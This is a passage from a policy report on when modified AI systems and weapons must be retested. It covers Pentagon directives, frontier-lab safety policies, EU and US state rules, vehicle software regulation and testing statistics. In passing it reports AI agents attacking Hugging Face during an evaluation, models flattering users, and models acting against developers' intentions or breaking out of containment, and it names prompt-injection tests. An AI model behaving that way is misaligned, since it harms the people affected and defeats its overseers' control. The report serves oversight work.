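The testing rule covers many more changes. Before fielding, a weapon normally undergoes an initial operational test, in which its intended users try it under realistic conditions. After that, any further change, substantial or not, requires "appropriate" testing to show that critical safety features still work. The rule also applies to semi-autonomous and exempt weapons. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs this testing.

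The directive relates the amount of testing to a weapon's *operating states*. An attack drone might have four states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A *state transition matrix* records which moves between states are possible. If an update adds a fifth state, such as waiting on the ground, testers must find out how the drone behaves in it. If an update lets the drone go straight from searching to attacking, the matrix has changed, and the director may require another operational test of the whole weapon.

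This method suits conventional software better than a retrained model. Retraining could leave the drone with the same four states and the same moves between them, but change which vehicles it tracks and attacks. The general duty to test would still apply, but the change might not trigger the directive's requirement to test the whole weapon again. The director could close this gap by defining the states more finely, for example treating "tracking a tank" and "tracking a lorry" as different states.

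The table applies the testing and approval rules to some invented cases.

| Change | More testing | New senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a drone on disguised tanks, when its approval already covered disguises | Yes | Probably not |
| The same retraining, when the approval covered only undisguised tanks | Yes | Yes, if the difference is substantial |
| Using the drone in towns, when earlier tests and the approval covered only desert | Yes | Probably |
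| Adding artillery as a target, when earlier tests included it but the approval did not | Perhaps none | Probably |
| Letting a semi-autonomous drone choose its own targets | Yes | Yes, unless another exemption applies |
| Retraining an exempt weapon that shoots down missiles | Yes | No |

### How far the 2023 text settled retraining

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, criticised the earlier policy for not explaining how the Pentagon would handle retraining. The 2023 revision addresses only part of this criticism. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

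Under the current text, a changed algorithm can require a new senior review, and smaller changes still need testing. To prepare for retraining, testers must confirm that they can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms "on new input data", and the senior officials check this again before fielding.

But the directive does not mention retraining by name, and it does not explain when one algorithm differs substantially from another. If a service compared designs, a model with the same structure and new training data would count as the same algorithm, and retraining would almost never need a new approval. The service could instead compare behaviour, but it would then have to test the retrained model to find out whether the model needed approval. Comparing behaviour costs more and takes longer, but it is safer, because in the fine-tuning experiments models with the same structure behaved very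 differently after training on harmless data.

Weapons that learn in use also remain a problem. The phrase "any further changes" presumably includes changes that a weapon makes to itself, so a strict reading of the directive would rule out learning during a mission.

### Testing the part and the whole

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers component tests, integrated-system tests, operational tests and the reuse of earlier results. The drone retrained to recognise disguised tanks shows how these can be combined.

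Testers could begin by running the old and new versions of the image model alone on the same thousands of stored pictures. This is quick, and it could show that the new model now mistakes farm trailers for tanks. They would then put the model into the drone, where vibration, a cheaper camera or a slow processor might make it perform worse. If the new model takes 0.4 seconds longer to identify a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, the vehicle moves 6 metres in that extra time, so the drone could aim at the wrong place even though the model identified the vehicle correctly. In an operational test, soldiers would use the drone against people trying to fool it. That could show whether operators who had learned to distrust the old model now accept the new one's suggestions too readily.

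Results on the drone's battery and warhead would probably remain valid after the retraining. Results on which vehicles it attacks would not, although the pictures from those tests would still be useful for comparing the old and new models. Results on its abort command would be only partly valid. The command itself may work as before, but a model that decides faster leaves the operator less time to use it.

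### The case for speed

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also leads to deaths, because soldiers have to fight with older weapons while the enemy improves its own. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon wrote that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon also acknowledged that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas".

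The same pressure applies to commercial models. *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy* (Machi, 2026) describes a January plan to have the whole military adopt AI faster. In June, the presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Replacing models regularly would make the question of retesting much more pressing.

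The Pentagon wants the Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a promise from the officials setting it up that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They propose to judge weapons by how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat, and to use the results to decide which ones the military buys in large numbers.

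This is a good argument for more testing of integrated systems. Exercises put the weapon, its operators and an opponent together, which a laboratory test of a model cannot do. But they can easily miss rare errors. If a retrained drone mistakes one friendly vehicle in 500 for an enemy, an exercise in which it meets 60 friendly vehicles has only about an 11% chance of showing a mistake. Combat would provide more data, but people might die before the error was found.

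### Senator Gallego's letter

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the planned rewrite. He feared that it would speed up fielding, compress testing or reduce commanders' ability to use judgement. He thought the likely victims included American soldiers and their allies as well as civilians.

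Gallego also warned that, after an accident, other countries might withdraw the access to bases and airspace that the United States depends on. An enemy could therefore try to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. A test that measured only average accuracy could miss this danger, because the enemy would look for the few inputs that make the weapon fail. Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and how the Pentagon would balance speed against the risk of manipulation.

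The letter warns of what a new directive might do, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon has cut any tests. The 90-day deadline was for writing a policy, and a policy written quickly could still require slow, careful testing. Gallego objected in part that 90 days left too little time to analyse how the changes might increase the risks. That objection is harder to answer, although the missed deadline may have given officials more time.

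The two sides may disagree less about testing than about approval. The Pentagon could shorten the wait for signatures without running fewer tests, and it could automate many of the routine ones. Its new software rules link operational evaluations to the automated systems that deliver updates, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Each new version could then go through the same basic tests within hours. Tests with soldiers and a thinking opponent take much longer, so they are the most likely to be cut if time is short.

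### Reusing approvals for counter-drone weapons

A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows more clearly how the Pentagon might speed up approvals. It covers weapons and other equipment used against drones. Many of the weapons are probably exempt from the directive's senior reviews because they defend bases or vehicles against incoming aircraft under an operator's supervision.

Under the memo, the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for an identical configuration and use unless a material change brings a new risk, according to the Pentagon's announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Reusing a review makes sense when the configuration and use are the same. After an update, the exception for material changes is as hard to apply as the EU's test for a substantial modification.

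Officials must also use what other parts of the government have already cleared, including individual components, to speed up their own decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo could encourage them to treat a whole system as approved because its components are, though it does not require this. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and if nobody decides within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. This deadline should shorten the legal review but not the testing.

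The memo also allows interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. Until more results arrive, such an approval could limit an updated weapon to the conditions already tested. Hegseth later issued a revised text, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

### Who will do the testing

The directive relies on people to notice when a change or a new environment calls for more testing. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were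 at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not show that the military neglects fielded weapons. But without monitoring, people may not notice that a weapon is operating in conditions it was never tested in.

The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut funding for the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under the directive, that office decides what further testing a changed weapon needs. Even if the new directive left the testing section unchanged,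 a much smaller office would probably have to examine fewer updates or examine them less closely.

Congress could make the present rules harder to weaken. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence authorisation act that would write the existing review process into law and specify testing criteria. The House committee's shorter version would instruct the Pentagon to update its directive and give the department more discretion. Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass Congress.

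The Senate draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If each entry recorded the exact software version, the operating conditions and the date of the last update, testers could see whether failures became more common after particular kinds of change. This would give them better evidence than the directive's operating states provide for deciding which updates need a full operational test.

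## When developers of the most capable models must test again

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, largely decide for themselves when a changed model needs new tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on severe dangers, such as a model that can automate AI research or help someone make a biological weapon. An update that merely makes a model flatter its users, like the one OpenAI withdrew in 2025, falls outside these policies. The EU and some US states have begun to add legal duties, but these rely heavily on the companies' own policies.

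### What sets off new tests

A policy can require new tests based on training compute (the amount of computing used for training), elapsed time, a measured gain in capability, a new deployment, or new tools. The table compares the latest published versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

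| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None since February 2026 | None | None |
| Elapsed time | A report on all released models every three to six months | None | None |
| Measured capability | A model significantly more capable, or riskier, than those already analysed | An update with an unexpectedly large gain | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
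| New deployment | Some public releases and some internal uses | Every frontier model released to the public, and some internal agents | The first external release of a new model |
| New tools | No separate trigger | Major new features that make an earlier report unreliable | Only if they count as new capabilities |

Anthropic's triggers require it to publish an analysis that draws on test results. Its regular Risk Reports describe its models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from automated research or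 from the model acting against the company's intentions.

OpenAI's policy deals most directly with changes around the model. It covers any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the policy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but there was no sign of a new version by early December.

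### The fixed multiples that developers dropped

All three companies once tied testing to *effective compute*, which measures a model's improvement as the extra training compute the old model would have needed to match it. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

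Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of a model if it had reached four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one. Two updates that each multiplied effective compute by 2.5 would therefore have triggered an assessment, because together they multiplied it by 6.25.

Anthropic also required an assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. These included better prompts and agent scaffolds, so an assessment could be due even if the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure the combined effect of such improvements.

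The interval was originally three months. Anthropic extended it in October 2024 because the shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. One round had finished three days late, and Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the delay let testers do a better job of bringing out the model's abilities.

The February 2026 rewrite removed both triggers. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave a broader reason for moving away from fixed thresholds and did not discuss the fourfold rule. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Repeating the quick tests at every fourfold increase would not have resolved this.

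The old rule's fixed multiple had the advantage of giving employees and outsiders something to hold the company to, even though estimating effective compute involves judgement. "Significantly more capable" leaves the company much more room to decide that an update does not qualify. Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

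### What developers repeat and what they carry over

Developers publish many of their test results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.1, an August 2025 update to Claude Opus 4, gives an example of the fourfold rule in use. Anthropic judged that the update met neither trigger, so its policy required no further testing. The company still ran many of its automated tests and kept the safeguards it had introduced for Opus 4.

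In November 2025, OpenAI published a short addendum for GPT-5.1 instead of a full new system card. The company repeated its tests for prohibited content, added tests on mental health and emotional reliance, and tested near-final versions for cyber and AI-research abilities. But it carried over its decision to treat GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and largely referred readers to the earlier card for the safeguards.

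Carrying over a cautious classification is safer than carrying over a finding of low risk. If OpenAI overestimated GPT-5.1's biological knowledge, the model had stronger safeguards than it needed. As with the council's output filter, test results for those safeguards are harder to reuse with a new model.

It has become harder to confirm that new models still pose a low risk. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a new report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the requirement depended on comparison with a fixed model rather than on a multiple of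 compute.

### Changed models under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and all three of these developers have signed. Before releasing such a model in the EU, a signatory assesses the model's risks and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

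The signatory has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include:

- further training, access to additional tools, or more computing power when the model answers, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
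- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the earlier tests were unreliable.

A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models on the market, it must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. The developer also runs lighter tests during development, at trigger points it sets itself. It can base these on time, compute, stage of development, user access or tools.

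The Code lets a developer do less if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. The developer has to make this comparison separately for each type of risk, and three conditions apply:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
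- It knows of no difference in the model's design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

The older model must generally have been fully assessed, and the developer must know enough about it to compare the two. If the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

Suppose a vendor compresses an approved model to make it cheaper to run. If the smaller model scores slightly lower on every biology benchmark, the vendor has a good argument that it is no better at helping someone make a weapon. The argument is weaker for harmful behaviour, because the compression experiments found that ordinary quality tests could miss changes in refusals. Those findings also make such a change foreseeable, so a vendor that had not tested refusals could hardly rely on the third condition.

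### Modified models under US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a report on each new model, and on each "substantially modified" version of an existing one, before or at the time of its release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

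The Act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides that a modification requires a report. The company therefore largely writes the definition it applies, whereas the EU's test for high-risk systems has companies apply a definition set in law. California can still penalise a large developer that does not follow its framework.

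New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it leaves much the same question open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, counts Illinois (SB 315) among the states with a similar framework.

Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* defends it by arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that detailed rules might quickly become outdated. Modified models are hardest to check when a company decides that no report is due, because officials may then have nothing to examine. Officials could ask developers to list recent changes that did not lead to a report and give a reason for each.

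### Two hard cases

The table shows how the rules would apply in two cases. In the first, a company takes a *checkpoint*, a copy of a model's weights saved during training, from a half-finished training run. It uses agents built on this checkpoint to write and test research code for three weeks, then switches to a later checkpoint. It never releases the earlier one. In the second case, the company leaves a released model's weights unchanged but offers the model in a new product that can browse the web, run programs and make purchases.

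| Rules | Internal checkpoint | New agent product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An analysis within 30 days, if the company determines that the risk is significantly greater | Possibly nothing before the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI | Covered if the agents are a substantial advance in capability | Covered if the earlier report no longer reasonably applies |
| Google DeepMind | Covered mainly if large-scale use for AI research poses a risk | Unclear if the weights are the same |
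| EU Code | Lighter tests at points the developer has chosen | A new assessment before release, if the tools materially undermine the safety case |
| California | A summary of internal risks, normally every three months, from large developers | A public report only if the developer treats the model as substantially modified |

Anthropic's 30-day period begins when the company determines that the risk is greater, not when its staff start to use the model, so the checkpoint could be gone before anyone outside the company read about it. The policy covers any model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but the company might say that research was not fully autonomous if employees checked the agents' code each evening.

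OpenAI has since introduced an earlier check. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Writing code that the company will use looks like internal deployment, so the checkpoint would need a review before starting that work. If the agents stayed in a sealed research environment, the company could still call the work research. The boundary between research and internal deployment therefore depends on what the checkpoint can access and how its output is used.

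The agent product is a better-known danger, and the EU Code addresses it most clearly because the Code mentions additional tools. Anthropic's current triggers compare models, so, read strictly, they might not cover a new product built on the same weights. Under its old six-month rule, the improved scaffold would at least have counted towards the next assessment. The experiments with tools suggest that testing the model in chat would not be enough, though earlier tests with equally powerful tools could cover what the product can do.

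OpenAI responded to such a change when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on the stronger safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had also trained a new model for the product, so the added tools were not the only change.

### A minimum testing period before internal use

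A proposal from November 2026 would require a fixed period of testing before any internal use of a new model, except in emergencies.

The argument for such a rule is that a model can do harm before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that staff could misuse an internal model, the model could act against the company's intentions, and someone could steal its weights. Rules that apply only at release also give a company a reason to keep using a model internally without releasing it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. It gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then held back from the public for four months. During such a delay, a company can use its strongest model to build the next one while outsiders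 study a weaker model.

A fixed period would also keep a release date from cutting testing short. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and test methods. METR received access to GPT-5 exactly four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of them on active testing. The post describes this as apparently the longest documented period among recent models. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, far fewer than the Code's 20.

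Anthropic's three-month interval, which led to rushed tests, set a deadline for finishing them. A minimum period would instead set the earliest date for starting to use the model. This would give testers more time, although a company could still waste that time on poor tests.

One objection is that testing is a form of internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a waiting period that began with similar evaluations would not have prevented the attack. The rule would need to specify how the company must contain the model during testing. OpenAI now believes that frontier models should train without live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its research systems.

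The rule would also have to define what counts as a new model. If a company saved a checkpoint every day and each one needed 20 business days of testing, almost every checkpoint would be out of date by the time staff could use it. If only the finished model counted, staff could use checkpoints without testing them. A workable rule would need a threshold in between, such as a set gain in capability since the last tested version. The company would then have to measure that gain, which was the problem Anthropic had with its fourfold rule.

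Companies may also object that waiting alone would help less careful competitors. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 2026 policy, warning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reason for a company not to adopt the rule alone, but it is a much weaker objection to a law that binds every leading developer.

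The emergency exception has a reasonable purpose. If criminals were exploiting a flaw in hospital software, a company might want its newest model to help fix the flaw at once. But a company could also call a competitor's new release, or a fault in its own product, an emergency. The exception would be safer if someone outside the company had to approve its use, and if it covered only the emergency task. Staff could then use the model to repair the hospital software, but not to train its successor.

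### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers produce a safety case before continuing a large training run. Safety cases usually support decisions to deploy a system, but the proposal would apply them earlier, to a model the developer may never release in its present form.

Such a case would have to cover a model that does not exist yet. If a developer stops a training run halfway and finds that the checkpoint cannot break out of its test environment, the finished model might still be able to. The developer therefore has to predict how much the model will improve or show that the environment would hold a much stronger one. Prediction is difficult, and when Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold safety margin in 2024, it said the science was not mature enough to predict the right margin with confidence.

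An argument from containment depends less on forecasts. The developer could cut the computers off from the internet, have separate programs monitor the model, and test both barriers with the strongest models it already has. But those models may be weaker attackers than the one in training. The developer could therefore test the barriers again with new checkpoints during training, at intervals short enough that the argument never has to cover a large jump in ability. Choosing those intervals still requires some estimate of how fast the model is improving.

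By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but neither is an outside reviewer. Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

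## Deciding how much to test after a change

A company or regulator can base the amount of testing on a change's likely effects. This approach falls between component review and system re-assessment. It relies on *change impact analysis*, a documented judgement of which earlier evidence the change has made unreliable. This lets testers repeat only the tests that matter, but if the judgement is wrong, they will repeat the wrong tests and get misleadingly reassuring results.

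### Eight steps

Suppose the council's software firm replaces the search software that chooses which stored documents the assistant sees. The model, the tools and the filter stay the same. The firm could then work through eight steps:

1. Record the old and new configurations exactly.
2. List the evidence that depended on the old search software. The results on the accuracy of letters depended on it, and so did those on instructions planted in documents. The payment limit did not, because a separate program enforces it.
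3. Run the dependent tests again on the new configuration.
4. Add tests for new hazards. If the new software also searches scanned attachments, for example, the firm needs tests with instructions hidden in attachments.
5. Compare the results with the baseline.
6. Use the new configuration for a small share of letters first.
7. Monitor the results for signs that the analysis was wrong.
8. Restore the old configuration if the results cross a limit set in advance.

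The first five steps need a set of tests that stays the same from one version to the next. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen collection of important cases and past failures that would run automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates, the search ranking or much of the document store changes. The tests look for new factual errors, weaker refusals, more leaks of sensitive data and worse bias, and they allow the new version's wording to differ from the old.

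The second step is the easiest to get wrong. The firm might leave out the output filter because nobody has changed it. But if the new search software retrieves more letters from other claimants, more drafts will contain their data, and the filter's old results will no longer show how much gets through. The firm could check for such mistakes by running a random sample of the tests it planned to skip. If the change has caused 2% of those tests to fail, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

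Some changes affect too much of the system for selective testing to be enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests targeted regression tests for minor changes, and re-evaluating the whole system when a change affects its core behaviour, physical authority or exposure to hazards. Replacing the assistant's model would normally require this full re-evaluation, so selective testing saves the most work on changes to tools, documents and limits.

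### Software updates in vehicles

Vehicle makers already work under a rule of this kind. Before a carmaker can sell a new type of car in the EU and many other places, an authority has to approve the design. The maker may then change the software in cars that people are already driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), a regulation from the UN's economic commission for Europe, requires manufacturers to consider whether:

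- they will have to modify entries in the documents behind the approval;
- test results "no longer cover the vehicle after modification";
- a changed function will affect the vehicle's approval.

The manufacturer also records each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those have an approval, and whether the update affects their compliance. It must document that the update passed its tests and whether the manufacturer asked an authority to approve it. According to the software company itemis, this assessment applies to every update, including those that a workshop installs by cable, and some updates require an extension of the approval.

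The regulation tracks configurations with an identifier called an RXSWIN, which covers the software relevant to a particular approval. The testing company UL gives the example of steering software, which comes under UN Regulation 79 and has an identifier that starts with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's number for that version.

The second question in the list is a better trigger for retesting than the size of an update, because it concerns the evidence. Suppose a manufacturer retrains the image model that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brakes. The brakes and the description of the function stay the same, and the update may be a small file. But the old pedestrian results came from the old model, so they no longer apply to the car. A much larger update that redraws the navigation maps might leave every safety result valid.

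The manufacturer makes this judgement first. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles in the UK, describes the regulation as audit-based in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. It assesses the manufacturer's system for managing updates and interviews the people involved. An authority that examines the process could miss a mistaken decision about one update, especially a decision that the update needed no approval. In the EU, the regulation has applied since July 2022 to newly approved types of car if the manufacturer's updates affect approved characteristics of cars already on the road, and since July 2024 to all other newly approved types.

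In May 2026, the UN group responsible for these rules set up a subgroup to develop approvals for components and separate technical units, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The group still has to decide whether such parts should have their own software identifiers.

### How many clean results are enough

After choosing tests, testers must decide how many cases each one needs. If a system fails each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, it passes all n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with passing every case. For small p, this rate is close to 3/n.

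In the earlier example, a reviewer found that the council's assistant did not disclose another claimant's data in any of 2,000 test cases. The true rate could still be 1.5 in 1,000. To claim with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, the reviewer would need about 3,000 cases without a disclosure. A single disclosure would raise the number of cases needed to about 4,700.

A system can meet the limit and still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. The firm therefore needs an assistant with a failure rate far below the limit, or a test large enough to allow for a few failures.

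The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those in real use. Three hundred letters, each reworded in ten ways, give 3,000 results but much less information than 3,000 different letters, since the assistant will probably fail on several versions of the same letter or on none. The calculation is also less reliable when there are attackers, because they choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure.

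### Comparing two versions

For less serious faults, testers usually want to know whether the new version is worse than the baseline. If they use the same standards as in the hospital example, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and the failure rate rises from p₁ to p₂, they need about this many cases for each version:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

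Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 cases per version. Large changes need far fewer. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly until a vendor silently updates the model and the figure falls to 71%. About 45 tickets per version would be enough to detect that drop.

Testers can often save work by giving both versions the same cases, as the researchers did with the 300 patients in the Fibresolve study. A case that both versions pass, or both fail, doesn't show which is better. The McNemar test therefore uses only the cases where the versions differ, to check whether many more changed from pass to fail than from fail to pass. Testers save more work when the two versions fail more of the same cases.

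| Design | Cases needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases for each version | 2,300 per version | 4,600 |
| Same cases, and the new version repeats all the old failures | 800 | 1,600 |
| Same cases, and the new version corrects half the old failures | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Same cases, but the failures are unrelated | 2,300 | 4,600 |

In each row, the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. Pairing should help most after a small change to the prompt or a tool, because the old and new versions probably fail on many of the same letters. It may not help much after the firm replaces the model.

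A language model can give different answers to the same input. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that this undermines ordinary software testing, which expects the same output each time for a given input. The paper suggests checking properties that should hold in every run. For instance, if testers change only the claimant's name, the benefit amount in the letter should stay the same, even if the wording differs.

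Random variation also affects the McNemar test, which treats each outcome as fixed. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of agents that fix software faults, ran each configuration once per task in its main experiment, so an agent could have solved some tasks by luck. The researchers repeated many of the runs to see how much the results varied between identical runs. A firm can measure this variation by testing the old version twice before it tests the new one.

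A result of "no significant difference" can mean that the test was too small. With 200 cases per version, testers would usually miss a doubling of failures from 1% to 2%. It is safer to make the firm show that any increase in failures is below a stated limit, as Fibresolve's plan did. If both versions really fail in 1% of cases, showing that the new one is no more than one percentage point worse takes about 1,200 different cases per version.

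### What an overall score hides

A small overall change can hide a large one in a particular group of cases. A bigger test won't reveal it if testers look only at the average. Suppose 150 of 3,000 test letters concern overpaid benefit, and errors in these rise from 3 to 30 while the results for all other letters stay the same. The overall error rate rises by only 0.9 points, which is within a one-point limit.

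One failed case may be due to chance, and an overall average may be too coarse to be useful. *CASPER* (2026), which proposes a way to choose regression tests after a change, therefore tracks *slices*, groups of related cases on which the model should perform uniformly. But testers who examine many slices will also find some differences by chance. With twenty independent slices and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testers can reduce this chance by dividing the 5% by twenty, but they then need more cases to detect a real decline in any one slice.

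Another way to find hidden changes is to count the cases whose outcome differs between versions. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed language-model systems, define a drift statistic:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome version t produces for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the probability that the next version produces a different type. Testers estimate D as the share of test cases whose outcome type changed.

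Suppose the assistant answers 800 of 1,000 test letters and sends the other 200 to a specialist. After an update, it sends the specialist 12 letters that it used to answer, and answers 18 that it used to send. The number answered rises only to 806, but D is 30/1,000, or 3%. The 18 letters deserve the most attention, because the assistant now answers them without a specialist's help.

Testers can easily misread the statistic in several ways:

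- It does not show whether a change was for the better. Some of the 18 letters may never have needed a specialist.
- It misses a change in content. If the assistant still answers a letter but now gives the wrong amount, the type of outcome is the same. Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness separately for this reason.
- It counts every change equally, so a needless referral has the same weight as an unauthorised payment.
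- It includes random variation. If the assistant's choice is a coin toss in 10% of cases, two runs of an unchanged version will differ in about 5% of cases.

Kaya's compression experiment showed that many verdicts can change while the overall rate stays about the same. Counting changed verdicts is therefore better for finding cases to inspect than for rejecting a version automatically.

### Small losses that add up

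Small losses add up if testers compare each version only with the one before it, a problem that the FDA's rule on comparisons addresses. If the council's assistant handled 95% of test letters correctly at its last full review, twenty updates that each lose half a point would bring it down to 85%, even though each would pass a one-point limit when compared with the previous version. If testers instead compared each version with the last fully reviewed one, the third update would fail because the total loss would be 1.5 points.

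Comparing with the baseline is also easier. The firm would need about 31,000 letters per version to detect a single fall from 95% to 94.5%, so in practice it would never notice one. It would need only about 140 per version to detect the fall from 95% to 85%.

Medical statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated several rules for approving updates. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that did not limit the overall rate of mistaken approvals, but two rules that limited this rate controlled bio-creep without blocking many useful updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such limits hold only if the data keep coming from an unchanging population. A hospital's patients and a council's letters both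 change over the years, so they don't meet this condition.

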